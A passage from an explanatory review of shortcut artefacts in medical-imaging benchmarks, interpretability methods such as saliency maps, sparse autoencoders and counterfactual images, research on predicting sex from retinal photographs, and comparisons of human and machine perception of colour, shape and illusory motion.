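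The leak is real but smaller than the headline figures suggest, because the formula does not correct for lucky guesses. If every microscope question has five options, guessing gets 20% right, and GPT-5.1 kept (43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20) = 57% of its above-chance accuracy without images. The problem is worse on yes-or-no questions, where a model that scores 70% with images would get a mirage score of 71% by guessing at random without them.

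Some of the answers come from general medical knowledge, and some probably come from test questions that ended up in the training data. Others come from habits in how people or programs write questions. To test how much a model could gain from these habits, the researchers took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the benchmark's private test set, it beat every leading model in the comparison, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A model can therefore score high on this benchmark without looking at an X-ray. The result is weak evidence about the radiologists' skill, because they had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions beforehand.

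Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the models under comparison gets right without the image. For the microscope questions they used three models, which left 240 of the 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. This procedure overcorrects. Three models guessing at random among five options would delete 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³) even if every question required the image. The procedure also keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 ended up below the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models involved in the cleaning.

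### Six controls

These cases suggest six controls. Each can expose some artefacts and will miss others:

| Control | What to do | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | Withhold the image and leave everything else unchanged | Answers that come from the question, the file data or leaked test questions | Anything in the image itself |
| Background only | Cover the object of interest, then train and test on the rest | Markers, borders and traces of equipment | Noise or sharpness that differs within the object |
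| Shuffled labels | Reassign the labels at random, retrain, and test on new cases | Faults in the test, such as the same patient in the training and test data | Hospital and scanner shortcuts |
| Implausible target | Use the same images to predict something they shouldn't show | Collections that make almost anything predictable | Shortcuts that go only with the real target |
| New sites | Test where nobody collected training data | Clues peculiar to the training sites | Clues that exist everywhere |
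| Matched groups | Compare sick and healthy patients from the same hospital, of the same age and so on | The factors that were matched | Factors nobody recorded |

The no-image control is easy to run, but the wording of the request matters. Benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse under that instruction than when the researchers left the image out without saying so, so asking for a guess underestimates how well a model can score without the image. For a classifier that takes only images, the equivalent control is a model that uses only the patient's record, like the one that ranked patients by hospital.

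A background that predicts the label can be a real signal, so someone still has to work out why it predicts the label. For example, heart disease can enlarge the heart's shadow, which lies outside the lungs. To detect differences that run through the whole image, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses small networks that respond only to a chosen property, such as sharpness or contrast. These networks could tell positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 collection. They could not do so in three collections curated by medical professionals, though those collections may still contain shortcuts other than sharpness and contrast.

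*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* warns that networks can find patterns even in random numbers, so after shuffling the labels only the score on new cases counts. The AUC on new cases should be close to 0.5. In the two-hospital example it would be, because a full shuffle breaks the link between hospital and disease along with every other link. A worthless model would therefore pass this control. Shuffling only within each hospital, as in the control for race probes, would reveal the shortcut, because the AUC would stay at about 0.80, the same as with the true labels.

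Training a network to predict something the images should not reveal shows roughly how high a score artefacts alone can produce. If a network can predict from X-rays whether patients eat refried beans with an AUC of 0.63, a claim that the same X-rays predict some new disease with an AUC of 0.65 deserves little confidence. Failing to predict bean consumption would not show that the dataset is free of artefacts, because a scanner used mainly for patients with one disease could give away that disease but may be unrelated to diet.

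Testing at new sites, the control many readers find most convincing, does not catch shortcuts that also work there. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain in the chest, and *SHORTKIT-ML* lists chest drains among the documented shortcuts for detecting that condition. A network that looks for the drain may do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis, because they have no drain yet.

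Matching patients by age would have prevented a common mistake during the pandemic. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most published COVID-19 studies took their negative images from a collection of children aged one to five. A network comparing these with images of adult COVID-19 patients could succeed by telling children from adults. But if doctors order bedside X-rays because patients are very ill, matching on bedside X-rays removes some of the real difference between mild and severe disease. Matching also works only for factors that someone has thought of. Mount Sinai had stored some X-rays with black and white reversed, and the researchers would not have known to match patients on this because they noticed it only when they looked through the images.

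## Finding the features behind an unexplained detection

Networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina even at a hospital that supplied no training data, so the result is probably not an artefact of one dataset. But it doesn't show which features the networks use. Without knowing the features, an auditor can't predict which patients or cameras will cause errors, and an eye doctor can't learn how male and female retinas differ.

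Researchers have several tools for finding such features, and each answers a different question. Applied to the bakery's third network, which used rack lines as a shortcut, they might give these results:

| Tool | Question | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Which part of the image affects the output? | The lower crust |
| Network dissection or feature visualization | What does one unit respond to? | Parallel lines |
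| Sparse autoencoder | Which directions in the representation carry separate features? | One for lines, another for flour |
| Counterfactual images | What change to the image changes the answer? | Adding lines raises the burnt score |
| Removal via balancing | How much of the performance depends on a named feature? | 60% of the AUC above guessing depends on the lines |

### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours an image according to how much each part affects the output. The simplest kind calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, a popular method, instead uses the network's last layer that still preserves where things were in the picture. For each unit k in that layer, a grid A_k records how strongly the unit responds at every position. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight α_k, the average effect on the output of a small increase in that grid,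 and adds the grids together:

map(x, y) = max(0, Σ α_k A_k(x, y))

Taking the maximum with zero removes everything that counts against the answer, so the map shows only the evidence in its favour.

Occlusion is a more direct method. The researcher covers one part of the image with a grey square, records how the output changes, and repeats this across the whole image. Occlusion can miss a feature that appears in several places, as happened with race in chest X-rays, because covering one copy leaves the others visible.

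Maps can also highlight areas that contribute little to a prediction. *Explainable Multi-Task Retinal Imaging Reveals Microvascular Signals for Systemic Risk Stratification* (2026), a pilot study, used retinal photographs to predict kidney abnormalities in people with diabetes. The maps for one network highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But masking the disc had little effect on performance, while masking the blood vessels lowered the AUC from 0.665 to 0.610. The maps for a second network highlighted the centre of the retina, so the masking results may not apply equally to both.

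Some methods fail a more basic test, which is whether their maps change when researchers replace the weights in a trained network's later layers with random ones. The maps should change a great deal, because the network has lost much of what it learned, but those from guided backpropagation, another popular method, hardly change. Guided backpropagation mostly traces edges in the picture, and these look meaningful in any image of an eye or chest.

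Even an accurate map gives only a location. If it highlights the optic disc, the network may be responding to the disc's size, shape or colour, or to the vessels that cross it.

### What a unit responds to

Network dissection automates the naming of units, which Zhou and colleagues had left to paid workers. It requires images in which people have labelled every pixel, for example as lamp, wood or red. For each unit, researchers mark the places where its response is in its top 0.5%, and compare them with each label:

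overlap = area with both / area with either

If the marked places cover 100 pixels, the lamps cover 80 and the two share 60, the overlap is 60/120 = 0.5. The unit gets the name of the label with the highest overlap, if that overlap is high enough.

This can find only features that somebody has already labelled, a serious limitation when the feature is unknown. If the labels include only discs, vessels and the fovea (the spot where vision is sharpest), a unit that responds to a dark ring around the disc will get a misleading name or none.

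Feature visualization doesn't need labels. It starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase a unit's response, with constraints to keep the picture fairly natural. For networks trained on everyday photographs, the results may resemble eyes, fur or arches.

Feature visualization is harder with medical images. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) applied it to a network that predicts sex from chest X-rays. Retraining the whole network raised its accuracy to 95.8% but made the visualizations harder to interpret. The visualizations also changed more with the method's settings than those from everyday photographs did. The method was least useful for the fully retrained network, the version that most needed explaining, but one network design is not enough to establish a general rule.

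### Sparse autoencoders

A network may spread one feature over many units, or use one unit for several features. A sparse autoencoder therefore looks for directions in the whole representation. It is a small network that takes a frozen representation r, converts it into a longer list of feature strengths f, and rebuilds the representation as r̂:

f = max(0, W_e r + b_e)

r̂ = W_d f + b_d

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise this objective, averaged over many images:

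‖r − r̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

The first term is the error in rebuilding the representation. The second term penalises feature strengths, so most of them end up at zero for any given image, and λ controls the size of this penalty. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, usually with its length fixed at 1. People name a feature by looking at the images in which it is strongest.

The penalty can also merge features that should be separate. Suppose a burnt loaf with rack lines has the representation (3, 4), where the first number comes from the lines and the second from the dark crust. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the autoencoder needs strengths of 3 and 4, a total of 7, but with the single direction (0.6, 0.8) it needs a strength of only 5. If lines and dark crust usually occur together in this proportion, training may produce one "burnt with lines" feature, which is particularly unhelpful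 for finding shortcuts.

Two autoencoders trained on the same representations can also find partly different features if they start from different random weights. Autoencoders can find features that look meaningful even in a network with random weights, so comparing against such a network is useful here, as it was for number units, where it changed the interpretation. Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to vision models such as CLIP, but most tests have used language models. None of the retinal studies below relied on sparse autoencoders.

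### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows what a picture would look like if one thing about it were different. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, produced such images with a system called StylEx. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier and check that it performs well on new images, with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more.
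2. Train an image generator to rebuild each picture from a list of numbers. The training penalises differences from the original picture and differences in how the classifier responds to it. The generator therefore has to preserve details the classifier uses, even if people would hardly notice them.
3. Raise and lower each number and record how the classifier's output changes. Keep the numbers that most often change it substantially, and discard those that push it in opposite directions in different images.
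4. Show the resulting images to a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists, who try to describe what changed and why it might affect the prediction.

Lang and colleagues tried this on eight tasks. They found several features that doctors already knew about, such as the spokes of a cataract and an enlarged heart. They also found that thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin. The panel attributed this to low haemoglobin being common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner.

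Some explanations were less convincing. For chest X-rays, a higher collarbone lowered the predicted chance that a patient was Black. The panel had expected the opposite, because collarbones appear higher in bedside X-rays and Black patients have higher rates of hospitalisation. It then suggested that the training data might have an unusually high share of White patients among the bedside images. That may be right, but if a panel can explain a result in either direction, its explanation needs a separate test.

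In other cases, the experts saw that something had changed but could not describe it. The generator can also produce unrealistic pictures, and it struggles with images that vary widely in background and pose. Lang and colleagues stress that the method does not establish causes. It can show that eyeliner changes the classifier's output, but not why eyeliner is associated with low haemoglobin.

### Removal via balancing

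Once someone has named a feature, removal via balancing estimates how much of a network's performance depends on it. The researchers who introduced the method had trained networks to predict patients' sex from magnified photographs of skin lesions, and these networks reached an AUC of 0.78 at hospitals outside the training data. To find candidate features, the researchers compared groups of images that the network mostly classified as male or as female, and generated pairs of similar images that it classified differently. They identified seven candidates, including hair, redness, the patient's age and the rulers that doctors place beside a lesion.

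The method leaves the images unchanged but alters how much each one counts in the test. Suppose 60 of 100 images of men contain hair, compared with 30 of 100 images of women. Two thirds of the images with hair are then of men, so each of these counts 3/2 = 1.5 times, and each image of a woman with hair counts 3 times. Images with hair now add up to 90 for each sex. Weighting the images without hair in the same way gives 110 for each sex. Hair no longer helps to distinguish men from women, and the researchers recalculate the AUC:

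share explained = (AUC before − AUC after) / (AUC before − 0.5)

Hair explained about 37% of the performance, equivalent to a fall in the AUC from 0.78 to about 0.68. All seven features together explained about 44%.

Balancing hair also partly balances anything that tends to appear with it. If every image with hair also contained a ruler, and no other image did, the method could not separate the effect of hair from that of the ruler. The result also depends on the test data. Only two test images contained the stickers that doctors use to mark a lesion, so stickers explained very little, whatever the network had learned about them.

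### Sex in photographs of the retina

Researchers have tried most of these tools to find out how retinal photographs reveal a person's sex. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained networks on data from 284,335 patients and tested them on two further groups of 12,026 and 999. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists had not known that the photographs contained this information, and their guesses about its source ranged from the shape of the vessels to traces of mascara. The mascara guess seems more plausible after StylEx's result with eyeliner.

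In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) showed that doctors could build a similar model without writing code. They gave an automated Google service 173,819 images of 84,743 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. On later images from the same study, the model had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. On 252 images from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, its accuracy fell to 78.6%.

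Nearly all of this fall came from 108 eyes with disease at the fovea. The model classified 69.4% of these correctly, compared with 85.4% of the other 144. Korot and colleagues took this as a sign that the fovea is important to the model. The evidence is fairly weak, because eyes with foveal disease may also differ in other parts of the retina, and the model was trained mostly on healthy people. The model also correctly classified 77.0% of 714 images that specialists had rejected as too poor to assess, so it can't depend entirely on fine detail.

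In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) predicted sex in a mixed group of clinic patients, with an AUC of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans of the retina. This suggests that a photograph captures only part of the difference between the sexes.

### From guesses to measurements

In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) tested a genetic explanation using their own network, which predicted sex with 82.9% accuracy. In most women, cells have two X chromosomes and switch one off at random, which might leave a mosaic pattern in the retina's light-sensitive cells. People with Turner syndrome who have only one X chromosome should have no such mosaic, so a network that relied on it should classify them as male. The network classified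 33 of 36 as female, so the mosaic is very unlikely to be the main feature it uses.

Dieck and colleagues then made occlusion maps for 120 photographs. The area around the optic disc had a strong effect on the network's prediction in 80% of them, and the centre of the macula, where the fovea lies, did in about half. The researchers drew boxes around the disc and fovea in 15,000 photographs, but the boxes' size and position did little to separate men from women. The maps had narrowed the search, but people still had to find and measure the feature. After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly, the researchers noticed a difference between men and women in the angles between the vessels that branch out from the disc.

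A Japanese group had already identified vessel angles as a relevant feature by starting from what was known about the shape of the eye. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024) summarise this work in *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*. Together, measurements of vessels, the optic disc and colour predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78 in people in their twenties and 0.80 in people over 40. On average, women had more oval discs, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener colour around the disc.

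Eye length explains only a little of this. Among the 1,653 people in the 2024 study, men's eyes averaged 23.71 mm and women's 23.28 mm, a difference of about half a standard deviation. By the formula used earlier for race, length alone would give an AUC of about 0.64, even if a network could measure it perfectly from a photograph.

Some of the difference may develop around puberty. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023) followed 109 schoolchildren and took 54 measurements of each child's retina. The AUC for predicting sex from these measurements was 0.56 at age 8.5, fell to 0.46 a year later, and rose to 0.73 by age 11.5. Even at 11.5, only five measurements differed significantly between boys and girls, and chance alone would produce two or three. Yamashita and colleagues argue that networks succeed by combining many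 small differences, which would also explain why looking for a single decisive feature has been so frustrating.

Another feature StylEx suggested was the visibility of vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina. Making them more visible raised the predicted chance that the patient was male. Lang and colleagues noted that earlier research had suggested the opposite, and their panel suspected something specific to the UK Biobank data, such as differences in short-sightedness or pigmentation. But the Japanese measurements support StylEx's result, since men in their twenties had stronger tessellation around the disc, a pattern that appears when choroidal vessels show through the retina. This makes a peculiarity of the British data a less likely explanation, although pigmentation and short-sightedness could still affect the pattern in both countries.

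Colour is probably not essential, however. Dieck and colleagues processed their photographs in a way that removed much of the difference in colour, and their network still did well.

### Teaching people to see the difference

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used maps and other visualizations only as a source of ideas. They listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's retinas and tested them on 100 images that had not been used to train the network. Nine were statistically significant, and five of those remained significant in another 400 images after correction for the number of tests. In men, the vessels were longer in total, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the disc was darker.

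Using separate images helps guard against chance findings. Delavari and colleagues criticise the original Japanese study for testing about 40 measurements on a single dataset without correcting for multiple comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of 40 tests would appear significant by chance.

Delavari and colleagues also tested 26 ophthalmologists. Before training, they did no better than chance or than 31 people without medical expertise. After a short training session on the new features, their scores rose by 2.63 standard deviations.

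This is strong evidence that people can learn something about the difference, but a large effect measured in standard deviations may still be a modest gain in accuracy. If the standard deviation were only 4 percentage points, a rise from 50% to about 60.5% would produce an effect this large. The results of Dieck and colleagues' online quiz are also a reason for caution. They taught 210 people to use features such as vessel angles and gave them 50 practice images with feedback, but the participants averaged only 54% on 50 test images. The best reached about 70%, and ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else. Delavari and colleagues taught different features to a specialist group, which may account for some of the difference between the two studies' results.

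### What the 2025 and 2026 studies add

In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) studied eyes with retinal vessels damaged by diabetes. They matched men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease, which left 2,967 images. Two networks predicted sex with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The saliency maps highlighted the macula in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. Delavari and colleagues suggest the disease may develop differently in the two sexes, but warn that the maps don't show which features or lesions the networks use.

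A simpler explanation may be that the researchers made each map for the sex the network predicted, and Grad-CAM keeps only the evidence for that prediction. Suppose a network adds up signs of "female" in the macula and signs of "male" around the disc, and predicts the sex with the higher total. If an eye scores 3 for the macula and 2 for the disc, the network predicts "female" and the map highlights the macula. If the scores are reversed, it predicts "male" and the map highlights the disc. The maps would then differ by sex even though the network uses both regions in every eye. The researchers also combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, the method whose maps hardly change when a network's later weights are random. Masking the macula in men's eyes would better test whether the network uses it there.

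The front of the eye also contains information about sex. *Investigating the capability of deep learning models to predict age* (Balal, Cox and colleagues, 2025) reports AUCs for predicting sex of 0.88 from images of rings reflected in the cornea, 0.81 from ordinary photographs and 0.73 from cross-sectional scans. The first two kinds of image can include the upper eyelid, which may have helped, as may make-up. There is evidence that women have a narrower angle between the cornea and the iris, but the saliency map did not highlight it. We can't tell from the map alone whether the network doesn't use the angle or the map missed it.

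In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) compare the 0.80 from their 42 measurements of adults over 40 with the networks' 0.97. They acknowledge that the measurements may miss part of the difference. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, reaching 0.97 would take nearly five independent sets of measurements, each as good as these 42. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different populations.

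The same study shows how sex can be the hidden feature behind another prediction. Smokers' retinas looked more masculine than non-smokers', but 69% of the men were current or former smokers, compared with 15% of the women. Within each sex, the difference was not significant. In this group, a network that detected only sex would predict smoking with an AUC of 0.78.

### What counts as an explanation

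To explain an unplanned detection, researchers should identify a feature that people can measure, show that it predicts the attribute in new data, and report how much of the network's performance depends on it. "Something about the optic disc" is too vague to measure, and a difference that appears in only one dataset may be due to chance.

The share of performance matters because the network may not use every real difference between men's and women's eyes. The five features that Delavari and colleagues verified in 2023 are good evidence about eyes but weaker evidence about Poplin and colleagues' networks, partly because the network that inspired those features had an AUC of only 0.73.

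| Feature | Can people measure it? | Does it hold in new data? | Share of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair in photographs of skin | Yes | Yes, at other hospitals | About 37% |
| Longer, more branched vessels in men's retinas | Yes | Yes, in 400 further images | Not established |
| Darker area around the disc in men | Yes | Yes, in the same 400 images | Not established |
| More visible choroidal vessels in men | Yes, as tessellation | Similar result in Japan | Not established |

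*An explainable AI framework for scientific discovery and high-stakes applications* (NUS CDE, 2026), an announcement from the National University of Singapore, describes a step-by-step method for turning patterns found by AI into testable hypotheses. *Retinalysis-Vascx* (Vargas Quiros, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) presents software that makes it easier to measure vessels in retinal photographs. A team could run such software on the test images for a network with an AUC of 0.97, balance the vessel measurements between men and women, and recalculate the AUC. If the AUC hardly fell, the network's performance would depend mostly on something other than the measured vessels.

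## Comparing machine limits with those of people and other animals

The people in Dieck and colleagues' quiz could barely tell men's retinas from women's, while Poplin and colleagues' networks did so easily. But the people had practiced on only 50 photographs and the networks had learned from hundreds of thousands of patients, so these scores don't show that human eyes can't detect the difference.

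### Performance and competence

The psychologist Chaz Firestone applies the distinction between performance and competence, taken from linguistics and child psychology, to such comparisons. Performance is what a system does in a particular test, and competence is its underlying ability, which may not show in the test. A toddler may know where a toy is and still fail to fetch it. Similarly, a network may give the wrong answer even though a probe can read the right one from its representation.

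Firestone suggests several ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Researchers can give the machine a human limit, for instance by blurring the edges of the image as peripheral vision does. They can also restrict people to the machine's list of labels, or give people and the machine different tasks that test the same ability.

Christina Funke and colleagues' checklist for comparing human and machine vision includes matching the conditions of the two tests. If people see a picture for a tenth of a second, they don't have time to look at a second spot, while a network processes every pixel. If the network receives a small copy of the picture, people should too. Both should have the same instructions and options.

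The number of options matters because it determines how often guessing succeeds. One simple correction is

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

A person who is right 75% of the time with two options has a score, corrected for guessing, of (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.50. A network that is right 50% of the time with 16 options has a corrected score of (0.5 − 0.0625)/0.9375 = 0.47, so their scores are nearly equal.

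A mismatch in how people and machines are tested can reverse a conclusion. Shimon Ullman and colleagues cut photographs down to the smallest pieces that people could still recognise. Trimming these pieces slightly further made human recognition collapse, but computer models' scores fell much less. This seemed to show that people depend on critical features that the models didn't use. However, the test used only pieces chosen at the limit of human recognition, not at the models' own limits. When Funke and colleagues used a similar procedure to find the smallest pieces that a network could recognise, trimming those made its recognition collapse at least as sharply.

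Small changes to the pictures can also spoil a comparison. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which tests how vision models group dots and shapes, exactly matches the stimuli of earlier experiments with people, because even adding an axis or a legend around the dots would make the human results useless as a reference.

Sometimes only performance matters. A hospital deciding whether a person or a machine should read X-rays at night wants to know which makes fewer mistakes on that ward, even if conditions there favor one of them. Competence matters more when conditions may change, because a failure caused by having too few labels to choose from is much easier to fix than one caused by missing information.

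### Light and contrast

Human vision is very sensitive in the dark. In a 1942 experiment, Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne found that people could detect a flash from which the eye's night-vision cells absorbed only about 5 to 14 photons. But the eye needs around half an hour in darkness to become this sensitive, and it can add up light for only about a tenth of a second, while a camera can keep its shutter open for minutes. A claim that a camera "sees better in the dark" is therefore incomplete without the exposure time, which is short for a self-driving car.

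For patterns, the usual measure is contrast:

contrast = (L_max − L_min) / (L_max + L_min)

where L is the amount of light from the brightest and darkest parts. Under good conditions, people can detect stripes with a contrast of about half a percent, if the stripes are neither too wide nor too narrow. An ordinary image file can't show stripes that faint in the middle of its range. It stores 256 levels, and two neighbouring levels near mid-grey differ in contrast by about 0.9% on a typical screen. A network that receives such files has no chance to match people on faint grey stripes, whatever it has learned, unless the noise in many pixels preserves the pattern as it did with the pulse in a video.

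A human threshold is the stimulus strength at which an observer answers correctly an agreed share of the time, such as 75% with two options. Thresholds exist because the nervous system is noisy, so a person sometimes detects a faint pattern and sometimes misses it. A frozen network usually computes the same numbers each time it receives the same image. In principle, a probe could therefore detect a difference of one intensity level in one pixel, which would make the threshold almost zero. Researchers have to add noise or choose a cutoff, and the threshold they report depends on that choice.

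Researchers can more safely compare the shape of the contrast sensitivity curve, meaning which widths of stripe need more contrast than others to be seen. In *From Images to Perception*, Hernández-Cámara, Malo and Laparra (2025) cite earlier evidence that networks trained to remove noise and blur reproduce the human curve. They also trained their own network, modelled on the retina and the first stage of the visual cortex, to rebuild about 200,000 photographs. They then compared how much distorting a picture changed each layer's activity with how bad people thought the distortion looked. The agreement was best in the layer that corresponds to the visual cortex, although the training used no human judgements. Some noise in the training images improved the agreement, but too much reduced it.

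### Colour

In 1942, David MacAdam showed that the smallest colour difference people can notice varies from colour to colour. On a colour chart, the shades that look the same as a reference colour form an ellipse around it, and these ellipses differ in size and direction. Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, tested whether 50 image encoders have similar ellipses.

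They chose 18 reference colours at several levels of saturation. Around each one, they sampled 250 colours inside the human ellipse and 250 outside it, and gave the encoder a plain patch of each. They then picked the 250 patches whose representations were most similar to the reference's. They measured the overlap between these and the 250 colours inside the ellipse by dividing the number of colours in both sets by the number in at least one, as in network dissection.

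The best encoders averaged about 0.22 for agreement with human thresholds, where 1 would be perfect. Ehab and colleagues conclude that this agreement is weak, that networks trained without labels generally agree best, and that larger models are not necessarily better than old ones.

The scores look wrong, however. Picking 250 of the 500 patches at random would put about 125 of them inside the ellipse, for an overlap of 125/375 = 0.33. An overlap of 0.22 means only about 90 are inside, which is worse than random. Picking the colours nearest to the reference on the chart would score far higher, about 0.86 by my calculation for an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. To score 0.22, an encoder would have to treat more distant colours as more similar, which is hard to reconcile with the study's maps, where the directions of similarity often follow the human ellipses. Until somebody explains the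 low scores, they are poor evidence about how finely these encoders distinguish colours. A factory that wants to detect off-colour paint should test pairs of its own paints instead.

### Shape

Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made the best-known comparison of how people and networks use shape. They created pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and calculated

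shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape share of about 96%, while ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, had about 22%. Training the same design on pictures with the textures of random paintings raised its shape share to about 81%, so the preference for texture depended heavily on the training data.

Earlier evidence on shape was mixed. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, argued that networks trained on photographs develop human-like sensitivity to shape. According to *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, the networks in that work recognised about 40% of silhouettes. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* reports that VGG-19, another older network, named only 5 of 40 silhouettes correctly,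 but those silhouettes carried the texture of a different object, which makes the test much harder. The correct shape label ranked 209th on average in the network's list. If the list had 1,000 labels, as it usually does for this network, random ordering would put the correct label at about 500 on average, so the network was using some shape information.

The shape share has a more general weakness, because it measures preference rather than ability. In one test in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026), five leading networks classified objects correctly by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%, which gives a shape share of 35/62, or 56%. People were right 87% of the time when told to classify by shape and 56% when told to classify by texture, which gives a share of 87/143, or 61%. The shares are close, although people classified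 objects correctly by shape more than twice as often as the networks did.

According to the paper, the two tests also differed in that people were told to attend to one property and the networks were not. This can't explain the whole difference in results, since the networks' answers matched either the shape or the texture in only 61% of trials. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) likewise measures the ability to process shape in its own right.

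People recognize objects better than most models do when most of the detail is missing. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested 50 people and more than 1,000 models on everyday objects whose outlines had been broken into disconnected fragments. People stayed highly accurate even when the outlines were very fragmented, while most models were near chance, which was about 8% with 12 categories.

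### More than 200 networks and a cat made of crosses

A September 2026 study in *iScience* compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. According to the German news agency dpa-AFX's report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. They turned some into black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur without an outline, or many small copies of an object lined up to fill the picture, which kept the detail but destroyed the overall shape.

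No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions, and every network did worse than people on silhouettes. Networks trained on images with text were closer to people overall, but they lost this advantage when an object's shape was disrupted or was the only clue. Neither dpa-AFX nor the German broadcaster Deutschlandfunk (2026) gives accuracy figures, so their reports don't show how large these differences were.

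In a follow-up, the researchers filled the outlines of objects and animals with small crosses. People could still name them easily, but most of the networks failed, labeling a cat or a butterfly "crossword puzzle", "chain mail" or "nematode". Firestone's distinction applies here. A cat-shaped patch of crosses does look rather like chain mail, and a network with a label for chain mail may choose it where a person asked to name an animal would not. Restricting the networks to the 48 categories, or probing their representations for the animal, would show whether they had lost the shape or had kept it but given more weight to the texture. Until that is tested, the result is strong evidence about how these networks label images but weaker evidence about what they encode.

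Researchers disagree about whether training can close the gap. Kayyam's *CNNs Don't See Shape* (2026) argues that networks that pass information in only one direction prefer texture because of their design, and that more data won't change this. But *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports near-human shape shares in networks whose training imitated how a child's vision develops. Children aged four to six have an average shape share of 88%. The Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step in How the Human Brain Perceives Shapes* also describes how AlexNet, a simple one-directional network, combined small pieces of a contour, though researchers had expected it to fail. Kayyam's claim therefore looks too strong, although neither result shows that networks can match people on silhouettes.

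Performance on simple shapes is also hard to predict from performance on objects. Vision-language models can recognise many objects but struggle with basic tasks such as telling apart two overlapping shapes. University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes this pattern as incredibly rare in people.

### Motion in a still picture

Illusions are useful for comparing limits because they separate what is in the picture from what an observer perceives. In the Rotating Snakes illusion, rings of coloured segments seem to turn although nothing moves. *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction* (Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2018) reported that networks trained to predict the next frame of a video reproduced this motion. *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images* (Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2022)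 reported that such networks, when tried on 1,500 further images, separated a group of illusions from the others.

Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) got a mostly negative result with ten other models in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?* These models estimate optical flow, the direction and speed of movement at each point in the image. Because people's eye movements contribute to the illusion, the researchers also shifted the picture by small amounts to imitate those movements. They then compared each model's output with a field of anticlockwise rotation, on a scale from −1 (the opposite rotation) to 1 (perfect agreement).

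Most models detected real rotation but produced nothing like the illusion. Only Dual, a model inspired by human vision, partly reproduced it. The grey, blue-yellow and red-green pictures all seem to people to turn anticlockwise. Dual's scores were positive for the grey and blue-yellow pictures when the shifts were small, but often negative for the red-green ones. Its scores were near zero for matched pictures that don't appear to move to people.

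These studies' results may conflict because the programs had different tasks. A program that measures movement between two identical frames should report none, so the illusion would be an error. A program that predicts the next frame relies on patterns in earlier videos, and some still patterns may resemble movement. In the newer test, the models' low resolution also prevented Rosario and colleagues from properly imitating peripheral vision, where people see this illusion most strongly.

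In another illusion, a stationary object seems to lie slightly to the left of its true position after people watch stripes drift to the right. *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in people, monkeys and networks. Twenty-two people watched drifting stripes, briefly saw a picture and clicked where the object had been. For the monkeys, the researchers trained a linear decoder to read the object's position from activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, and then applied it to activity recorded after the monkeys had watched the stripes.

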